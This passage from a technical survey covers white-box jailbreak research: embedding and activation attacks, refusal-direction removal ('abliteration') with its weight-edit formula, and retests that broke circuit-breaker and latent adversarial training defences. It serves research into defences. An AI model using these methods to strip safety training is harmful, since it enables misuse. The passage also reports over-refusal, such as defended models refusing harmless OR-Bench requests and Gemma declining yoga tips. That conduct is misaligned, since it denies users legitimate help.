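For this reason, Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use an embedding attack as an upper bound on what text attackers could achieve. The bound holds for the best possible vector, which a given search may not find. But the loss changes smoothly as the vectors move, and the target is only a short opening, so a competent search with no limit on $\delta$ should nearly always succeed. Their attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on Gemma 2 9B and 93.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, both of which had only their developers' safety training.

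Because attackers can change embeddings so freely, a successful attack may reveal nothing about the model. One vector can hold more than a thousand words of text, so in principle an attacker could put the answer in the input. This is unlikely in Schwinn and colleagues' attack, because their target response contained only an agreement to help.

### Limits on the perturbation

A bounded attack also requires the perturbation $\delta$ to satisfy $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. If a step makes $\delta$ longer than $\varepsilon$, the attacker shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a perturbation of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).

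For images, $\varepsilon$ has a natural meaning because a small enough change is invisible to a person. People don't see embeddings, so an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to limit the change. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they wanted to test the worst case. A bounded attack is more useful for measuring how far the input has to move before the safeguard fails. A model that withstands a bounded attack at one radius may fail at a slightly larger one.

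A very small change to a prompt's embeddings can be enough to get past a refusal. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to each token's embedding, without using gradients. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 made GLM-4-9B, an open model, give an unsafe answer to a request it had refused. Other runs produced gibberish or an answer in another language, so the attacker has to try several times.

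Hidden activations need more care because their typical size varies between neurons, so the same radius may be tiny for one and huge for another. Casper and colleagues rescaled the distances to account for this but found no clear difference. They also clipped every perturbed activation to the range seen in the unperturbed batch, to keep the attack in a region the later layers normally handle.

### One perturbation for many requests

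The attacks above optimise a separate perturbation for each request. A universal attack looks for a single $v$ that works on all of them, by minimising the average loss over $N$ requests:

$$\min_v\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(e_i \,\|\, v),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\|$ means that $v$ follows the request's embeddings $e_i$. This problem is harder, but the attacker solves it once and can then reuse $v$. It also removes most of the doubt about whether $v$ itself supplies the answers, since $v$ can't contain answers to requests that the attacker didn't have when optimising it.

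Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal perturbation for Llama 2 on 130 requests and tested it on the other three quarters of the dataset, where it succeeded on 93.6% of requests after 90 steps. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples for 50 steps reached 88.8%, but used four times as much memory and required examples of harmful answers. The two attacks had similar success rates, but the researchers tried only one fine-tuning set-up, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is generally stronger.

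They also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions correctly, and the retrained one answered 3.6%. The best universal attack raised this to 30.9%, compared with 25.5% for separate perturbations for each question, which seemed to overfit. Both attack figures count a question as answered if any attempt was right. Sampling 100 answers per question without an attack reached 27.8%, so the knowledge was not hidden very deeply.

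### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a change to the hidden activations that needs no gradients and works across requests. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

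$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

They did this at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these candidates, they kept the one that best suppressed refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, with little effect on anything else. Removing it means replacing each activation $h$ by

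$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r$$

The dot product $h\cdot r$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$, and the subtraction takes exactly that much away.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then $d$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $r$ is (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful request with $h = (5, 5)$, the dot product is 3 + 4 = 7, and

$$h' = (5,\,5) - 7\times(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

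The dot product of $h'$ with $r$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the part of the activation at right angles to $r$ is unchanged. Harmless activations average 1.4 along $r$, not 0, so the projection moves every activation past the harmless average. Some later versions of the method correct this flaw.

Arditi and colleagues apply the projection at every layer and token position so that no layer can restore the component. This sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models. Adding $d$ at a single layer increased refusals. For example, Gemma 7B then declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

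An attacker can also build the projection into the weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the activations passed between layers, the edit is

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

The output of $W'$ is the output of $W$ with its component along $r$ removed, so the edited model behaves exactly like the original model with the projection applied at runtime. The edited model is an ordinary model file that anyone can share. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Practitioners now call the technique abliteration.

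On 159 HarmBench requests, the edit succeeded 79.2% of the time on Qwen 7B. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded only 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines, but 79.9% without it. The figure without the prompt matters more here, because an attacker who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. The edit did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on the exam benchmark MMLU after the edit, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, including by 2.3 points on Llama 3 70B.

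### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found a harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful.

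Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions whose combinations also controlled refusal. Each set and its combinations form a cone. More of the directions worked poorly in larger cones.

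Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one at an early layer can weaken the other at later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, each weaker than the last, but on Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction.

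An attacker may not need to remove every refusal direction, even if a model has several. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice and of incomplete questions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding any of these directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any one category overturned at most 14.1% of refusals, while removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 overturned 81.1%. Part of the dispute may therefore come from differences in which requests are averaged to compute a direction.

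Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing one direction wasn't enough for the larger Qwen3 reasoning models. Removing only the difference-of-means direction gave a success rate of 80% at 1.7 billion parameters, 51% at 4 billion and 7% at 8 billion. Removing five directions, found by a different method, raised the 8-billion figure to 73% but reached only 19% at 14 billion. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since removing a single direction had worked on the older Qwen 72B.

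Developers may also have made newer models harder to edit. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested this on older and newer releases from four model families. The table gives the share of 972 harmful requests that each model still refused. The middle column shows results for a refined single-direction edit. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) adjusts weight matrices until their outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones, without estimating a direction.

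| Older → newer model | No edit | Single direction | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 4% → 14% | 6% → 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 45% → 40% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 4% → 65% | 13% → 11% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 56% → 74% | 7% → 4% | 5% → 4% |

Olmo 3.1 resisted the single-direction edit far better than its predecessor did, but it had no such advantage against ARA. The single-direction edit removed most of the new Qwen model's refusals. On every newer model, at least one of the two edits left 14% of refusals or fewer. Young ran each edit only once on these models, and repeated runs on smaller models varied by about nine points, so only the large differences are meaningful. Young's search was also short, and someone else's ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B left 26% of requests refused, compared with 40% for Young's.

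Resistance to a single-direction edit is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is robust. The edit may have failed only because the attacker estimated the direction badly, removed too few directions, or used the wrong kind of edit.

### The dispute over realism

Nobody can mount these attacks through a text API, because the user can send only text and the company's server looks up the embeddings. For this reason, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, say embedding attacks are an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models and are mostly relevant to open ones.

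Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run embedding attacks, but they can also fine-tune the model or delete its refusal direction, so embedding attacks may not add much to the danger. The stronger reason to use them is to test defences. Experience in other areas of machine learning suggests that unconstrained continuous attacks should succeed every time, so when a developer reports that a model withstands them, the most likely explanation is that the attack was poorly tuned. Schwinn and Geisler used this reasoning to break a defence called circuit breakers, and they advise caution in reporting such robustness.

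Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can't produce every possible hidden state, so a latent attack may expose a failure that users who can only type prompts could not trigger. They use latent perturbations as stand-ins for failures that developers haven't foreseen, and don't aim to stop attackers who can access the activations.

Text attacks can exploit at least some of the same weaknesses. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that would suppress one of their independent directions. The resulting suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. *JailBound* (2026) optimises an embedding with gradients, then converts it to text before testing it on the target. *Understanding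 and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training against larger embedding perturbations gives a better guarantee against text attacks.

The main evidence for robustness here is Easley and Farquhar's defence, which trains a model to represent a disguised harmful instruction in the same way as a plain one that it would refuse. The strongest version cut the success rate of their embedding attack from 95.3% to 49.2% on Gemma and from 93.8% to 28.1% on Llama. The defended models still have inputs that break them, but the same search finds these inputs less often. The figures are suspect by Schwinn and Geisler's standard, since a better-tuned attack might succeed much more often.

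That could matter a good deal to an attacker limited to text, whose search is already harder. On Gemma, the defence cut the success of PEZ, the text attack that rounds its vectors before every run, from 57.1% to 1.5%. But PEZ is a weak attack on chat models, and a stronger one such as GCG might do considerably better.

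## Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training under white-box attack

Standard refusal training grades a model on the text it writes, while representation methods work on the hidden activations that produce the text. Two representation methods, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT), had very low reported attack success rates in 2024. Circuit breakers push the activations behind a harmful answer away from their usual direction, so that the model can't finish the answer. LAT trains a model to refuse while an attacker disturbs its activations. Researchers have since retested circuit breakers with stronger attacks, and most of the reported robustness disappeared, but there is less evidence on LAT.

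### How circuit breakers work

A defence trained on some jailbreak wordings may fail on the many others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore targeted the activations behind a harmful answer instead of the prompt. A model has to form activations that represent harmful content in order to write it, however an attacker elicits it. Training that disrupts those activations should stop new attacks as well as known ones.

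The method, representation rerouting (RR), needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored language model. They removed anything that closely matched HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Because Llama-3-8B already refuses most harmful requests, the researchers made two adjustments. They added refusals to the retain set so that training would not erase them. They also removed the request from harmful examples and kept only the answer. With the request included, the model's activations might mostly represent a coming refusal, and training would then disrupt the representation of refusal instead of the harmful content.

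Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and LoRA changes the other. Both copies read the same text. Let $h$ be an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ the matching activation in the trained copy, with the subscript $s$ for text from the circuit breaker set and $r$ for text from the retain set. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_s\cdot h'_s}{\|h_s\|\,\|h'_s\|}\right) + c_r\,\|h_r-h'_r\|$$

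The fraction is the cosine similarity of the old and new activations on harmful text, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the old activation is (3, 4). If the new activation is (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the first term is large. If it is (−4, 3), the similarity is 0 and so is the term. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), lowers the similarity to −1, but ReLU replaces that with 0, so the term gets no smaller. Training therefore stops turning the new activations away from the old ones once they are at right angles.

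The second term is the Euclidean distance between the old and new activations on retained text. If an activation changes from (3, 4) to (3, 4.5), the term is 0.5. Training minimizes this term so that the model changes little on harmless text.

The weights on the two terms change during training. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weight on the harmful text starts at 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retained text rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

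The loss doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the harmful answer, and the model often writes gibberish. When Zou and colleagues forced the defended Llama-3 to begin a harmful answer, its activations diverged from the original model's from layer 10 onwards, before it had generated any words of its own. Layer 10 was the earlier of the two layers to which they had applied the loss. They also tried other targets for the activations. Training did not converge when they used one fixed random direction, as an earlier method for removing knowledge had done.

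### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench requests with attacks that the training had not used. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B + RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
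| Hidden activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack on hidden activations adds or subtracts a direction associated with refusal.

Capabilities barely changed. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of 10, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Its average over six standard benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3.

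The best support for the idea behind RR comes from a comparison with R2D2, a Mistral model trained against GCG suffixes. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against the RR model. But prefilling succeeded against R2D2 46.9% of the time, and the embedding attack about as often. Training against harmful content seems to have generalised to new attacks much better than training against one attack did. It generalised less well to new kinds of content. Models trained on a single category of harm were best protected against that category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other categories than training on a broad one.

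Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that monitors the activations without changing them. A small classifier reads them as the model writes and stops the answer if it detects harm. On Llama-3, this held the embedding attack's success rate to 12.2%, close to the 9.6% with RR. However, the researchers acknowledge that the attack was not designed to fool the classifier, which a well-informed attacker would try to do.

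### The image test

The same paper applies circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers trained only the language part and left the image encoder unchanged. They collected 133 harmful requests that each refer to an image, 54 from HarmBench and 79 from a second benchmark, and labelled the answers by hand.

The attack used projected gradient descent in its original form, with 1,000 steps per image to find pixel changes that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing. It could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, four times the limit in the earlier cat example.

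| | Original model | With a safety prompt | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| PGD on the image | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |

The safety prompt, an instruction to refuse anything harmful, worked fairly well until someone attacked the image, but was useless against that attack. With RR, the attack succeeded on 19 of the 133 requests. Scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point of the original model's.

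This is a good result under a white-box attack, but the attack aimed for one fixed reply. Such a search can get stuck even when the model could be made to give other harmful answers, so 14.3% is best read as a minimum success rate. The same paper's embedding attack also targeted an opening that agrees to the request, and its low success rate turned out to be weak evidence about the defence.

### Schwinn and Geisler's re-evaluation

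The 9.6% attack success rate for input embeddings in the original results was surprisingly low. As the previous section explains, an attacker who can set embeddings freely should nearly always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) therefore suspected a problem with the attack and retested the released models with three changes to it.

Two of the changes, a different optimiser and a different starting point for the vectors, together raised the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. Neither change gives the attacker new access, so the vectors that broke the models were already available and the original search had missed them.

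The starting point matters because training may have left the loss almost flat where the search begins. The gradients there then give little indication of where to go, even when a successful vector lies further away. The optimiser determines how gradients are turned into steps, and a poor choice can make those steps too small to leave a flat region or too large to settle on a successful vector. Circuit breakers may well have created such flat regions, though the success rates alone are not enough to show this.

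The third change was to sample up to 20 answers per request and count the attack as successful if any was harmful. This brought the success rate to 100% on both models.

Later work now routinely cites this result. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which attacks and then rebuilds a different representation-level defence, cites it as part of the standard that new defences of this type must meet.

Zou and colleagues limited their claims for this test, calling optimised embeddings "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs" in a caption. But their introduction lists robustness to embedding attacks among the paper's main results, as a proxy for the worst case. The attack they used was not close to the strongest available, so the test cannot serve as that proxy.

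### Counting success over repeated answers

Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack on the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. HarmBench's usual procedure ignores this and scores only one answer, built from the most likely token at each step. Suppose instead that each sampled answer is harmful with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful answer among $k$ is

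$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $k = 20$, this is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 98.8%. A 5% chance per answer gives 64.2% over 20 answers, and a 1% chance gives 18.2%.

The fairest comparison with the original 9.6% is 51.7%, because the third change also makes success easier to achieve. The jump from about half to 100% therefore does not mean that the third change made the attack twice as strong. The extra samples show how the failures were distributed. If a model always complied with half the requests and never with the others, the average success rate would be 50%, and it would stay at 50% with 20 samples per request. The rate for the circuit breaker models rose to 100%, so they did not reliably withstand the attack on any request in the test.

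The appropriate count depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded the weights can generate 20 answers at almost no cost and keep the best one. If the model runs on a company's server, the company might notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 answers for 33% of the requests on which the attack failed. The risk is greater with circuit breakers, because judges may do badly on garbled answers that start out compliant. A tester who counts an attack as successful when any answer is flagged should read the flagged answers.

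*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes repeated sampling part of the attack and reports large gains in success rate and efficiency. It also finds that on most models, optimising the prompt mainly makes refusals rarer, without making the compliant answers more harmful. An attacker can therefore run fewer optimisation steps and draw more samples instead.

### Retests with text

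Three later tests of circuit breakers used ordinary text instead of embedding attacks. This matters because a company that keeps its weights private could still rely on circuit breakers if only embedding attacks broke them.

Geisler and colleagues ran GCG on the defended Llama-3 with the two objectives described earlier. With a fixed target reply, it succeeded on 2% of 200 HarmBench requests, which matches the original finding. With the REINFORCE objective, which rewards any harmful answer the model produces, it succeeded on 23%. They then gave the search a better seed, a harmful answer that an earlier attack had obtained from the undefended Llama-3, and it succeeded on 50%. This last figure covers only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended model, so the like-for-like comparison with the 2% is the 23%, although the paper's abstract uses the 50%. Without circuit breakers,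 the same attack succeeded on 73%. Many of the defended model's answers also deteriorated into a kind of stutter towards the end.

The target reply had looked like a weak point from early on. Days after the models were released, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), by the research group Confirm Labs, reported getting past the defence by changing the opening that the attack aimed for. A critic on LessWrong objected that the group had tuned the opening on one request and then tested it on the same request, and added that a defence which makes each success take several times more effort would be a very strong result. A member of the group answered that they had not searched extensively, since the fourth opening they tried had worked. One example can't give a success rate, but Geisler and colleagues' larger test also suggests that the choice of opening matters. When they used openings that a separate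 method had selected for the defended model, even the fixed-reply attack reached a 14% success rate.

Conversations that last several turns get past circuit breakers more easily. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and escalates. A language model wrote the attacker's messages, with up to ten turns per attempt. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the defended Llama-3, only slightly less often than on the original model. Zou and colleagues had said they were concerned with single-turn conversations, so this is a gap in coverage more than a contradiction of their results. The automated scores did not always match the researchers' judgments of what counted as a success, and the researchers verified only five conversations by hand.

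The most complete failure came in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks. The model proposed a prompt, received a score for the target's response and updated its weights accordingly. It succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

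This attack uses no gradients from the target and produces readable text, so the reasons for calling embedding attacks unrealistic don't apply to it. It needs a great many attempts, though, and useful feedback on each one. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. Circuit breakers may still make attacks considerably harder, but the result contradicts the original hope that they had made harmful answers unreachable.

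Zou and colleagues also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on the activations. In their tests, every attack on Cygnet had a 0% success rate except the embedding attack, which reached 7.9%. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion, someone jailbroke it in three hours.

### The cost on harmless requests

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so Zou and colleagues also measured refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The refusal rate on Llama-3 rose only from 2.2% to 6.2%. Confirm Labs used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests with alarming wording, and saw refusals rise from 4% to 38.5%.

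Both figures seem to be right. One participant in the discussion reran the WildChat test and got roughly the original numbers. Real conversations seldom contain suspicious words, whereas OR-Bench prompts are full of them. The defended model refused to help someone with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law", apparently because of that phrase. But it did more than match words, since it correctly refused a question about putting a boss "to sleep forever". Another participant thought some of the refusals were acceptable, such as declining to explain how to install Python without doing anything illicit.

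The refusals also make the security results harder to interpret. Making a model refuse more readily is an easy way to lower an attack success rate, so some of the improvement may come from a shift in what the model treats as harmful. Confirm Labs raised this objection but still described circuit breakers as a major step forward.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found damage that refusal rates miss by measuring how often a defended model answers harmless requests with gibberish. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, the Llama-3 circuit breaker model did so 77.1% of the time and the Mistral one 22.1%. The Llama-3 model's refusal rate on the same requests fell by 48.6 points, presumably because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal. Judged by refusals alone, the defence would have seemed to make the model more helpful. Standard benchmarks also showed little of this damage,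 with scores falling by 0.18 points on MT-Bench and 1.6 on MMLU.

These requests are chosen to sound harmful, so the 77.1% figure doesn't apply to everyday use. But it does suggest that the circuit breakers depend too much on the subject of a request rather than on whether the answer would do harm.

The same tests confirm that circuit breakers stop standard GCG. Suffixes optimised directly on the defended models succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3 and 2% on Mistral, and suffixes carried over from 19 other models did no better. Wertheizer and colleagues' own defence pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model. It produced no gibberish on OR-Bench, but PGD on the embeddings, a continuous attack, still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models they defended.

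### Latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers specify where the activations on harmful text should not point. LAT leaves their position open and asks only that the model behave well when something pushes them around. Casper and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the method, write it as a contest between the model's weights $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each training example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

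As before, $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ are the layers on either side of the perturbation, and $y_i$ is the correct response, such as a refusal. In the inner problem, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ that most increases the loss on $y_i$. In the outer problem, the developer holds this perturbation fixed and takes an ordinary training step, which changes the weights so that the model refuses anyway. The two steps alternate on fresh examples, so the attacker always faces the current model.

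Suppose a model refuses whenever one number inside it exceeds 2. Harmful requests produce a 3 and harmless ones a 0. An attacker who can shift the number by 1.5 brings a harmful request down to 1.5, and the model complies. Latent adversarial training (LAT) might raise the number for harmful requests to 4, so that it stays at 2.5 even after the largest shift allowed in training, and the model still refuses. But an attacker who controls the activations need not stop at 1.5, and a shift of 3 would lower the number to 1 and make the model comply.

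Casper and colleagues accept this limit because they aimed to guard against unforeseen failures. In image classification, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks 68% more than training on perturbed images did. In a text classification task, its advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was only about 1%. Under certain settings, both forms of adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger the researchers had planted, even though the training examples never included the trigger.

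Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific job. In their targeted version, the perturbation makes a particular harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$ more likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

For the lock request from the first section, the attacker would look for the perturbation that best draws out the instructions, and the developer would train the model to refuse despite it. The researchers perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt positions. A penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests helped keep it useful. The results for Llama-3-8B, as judged by StrongREJECT, are below.

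| | Original | Extra refusal training | Extra refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The middle column, which covers extra refusal training without perturbations, is the baseline for the perturbations. This training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. Adding perturbations removed at least half of the remaining vulnerability to GCG and reversed the increase in vulnerability to PAIR that refusal training alone had caused. It also lowered MMLU scores by about two and a half points. On Llama-3, the researchers always combined latent perturbations with perturbed embeddings, so we can't tell from these results how much the latent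 perturbations contributed.

LAT took much less computation than R2D2, which must run a GCG search during training. On Llama 2, the full method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

None of the six attacks in the evaluation optimised embeddings or activations. GCG and prefilling do exploit access to the model, but circuit breakers had also kept the success rates of both below 4% on Llama-3 before better attacks were developed. Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that jailbroke their defended Llama-3, though they describe this as relatively difficult. Their automated judge probably counted too many attacks as successful, since they estimate that in some cases more than half of the successes it reported were false positives.

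Two later papers extend LAT. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the chosen harmful answer as a target so that training covers a wider range of bad behaviour. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness and without excessive refusals. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute needed for training by learning a small low-rank change to the activations and computing the attack on a cut-down copy of the model. It tests only text classifiers, so its results don't show whether a chat model trained this way would refuse harmful requests.

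### How LAT changes the refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in a few directions in Llama 2 7B. One might expect LAT to spread refusal over many directions instead, since a model that relied on only one would be easy to disrupt.

Each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions gave a difference vector, computed by subtracting the activations for one instruction from those for the other. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in these vectors, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In the original chat model, the first two directions accounted for 49% and 5% of the variance. After latent adversarial training (LAT), they accounted for 54% and 20%. After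 training with perturbed embeddings, they accounted for 44% and 5%, similar to the original model.

A more concentrated representation should be easier to remove. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model by averaging, removed it at every layer, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Llama 2 7B version | Still refused after deletion of its own direction |
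|---|---|
| Original chat model | 20.4% |
| With LAT | 16.9% |
| With perturbed embeddings | 38.1% |

The 3.5-point gap between LAT and the original model is too small to support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%). It is safer to conclude that LAT gave no protection against an attacker who computes the direction from the defended model itself. The advantage of training on perturbed embeddings is much clearer.

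The LAT model resisted the attack somewhat better when the attacker used a refusal direction taken from the original model. But the direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective of those tested against all three versions, so a tester who reused the original model's direction would have overestimated the defence. These findings come from one model and from untargeted LAT with perturbations at a single early layer, and may not apply to targeted LAT.

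LAT can do better when the test attack resembles the one in training. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training has given image classifiers real robustness only when the attack was optimised during training, and only against the same class of attack. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) gives an example with language models. Its attack blends the activations of a harmful request with those of a harmless one, and it succeeded 94.1% of the time on average across five undefended models. The researchers then trained each model against the attack and optimised the attack again on the defended version. Training on harmless data alone lowered the success rate only to 85.6%, so most of the protection came from the adversarial examples. They did not test the defended models against GCG, removal of a refusal direction or other latent attacks, and they did not measure whether the models were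 still useful.

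## Why surviving black-box attacks does not show white-box robustness

Circuit breakers held up in their first tests largely because the attacks were weak. Testing a safeguard only through a chat window also leaves out every attack that requires the model's weights.

### The inclusion argument

A white-box attacker can type any prompt that a black-box attacker can, and can also mount attacks that need the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore calls the black-box setting a strict subset of the white-box one.

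Write $B$ for all black-box attacks, $W$ for all white-box attacks, and $T$ for the few black-box attacks that a tester actually ran. If $S(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, then

$$\max_{a\in T} S(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in B} S(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in W} S(a)$$

The tester measures how often black-box attacks succeed, but white-box robustness depends on how often white-box attacks succeed. If the black-box success rate is high, the safeguard is weak against both black-box and white-box attackers. If it is 2%, the white-box success rate could still be anything from 2% to 100%.

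Testers can raise this lower bound by combining attacks. Suppose one attack gets the model to answer requests 1 to 40 out of 100, and another gets it to answer requests 41 to 80. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both gets 80 answers. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. The result is still a lower bound, since an attack that nobody tried might work on the other 20.

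The inequality compares the best possible attacks, which may be stronger than any that exist, so a particular black-box attack can still beat a particular white-box one.

### What a gradient adds

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model to explain why gradients are so effective. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above zero. The score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. A harmful request scores 0.5, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01.

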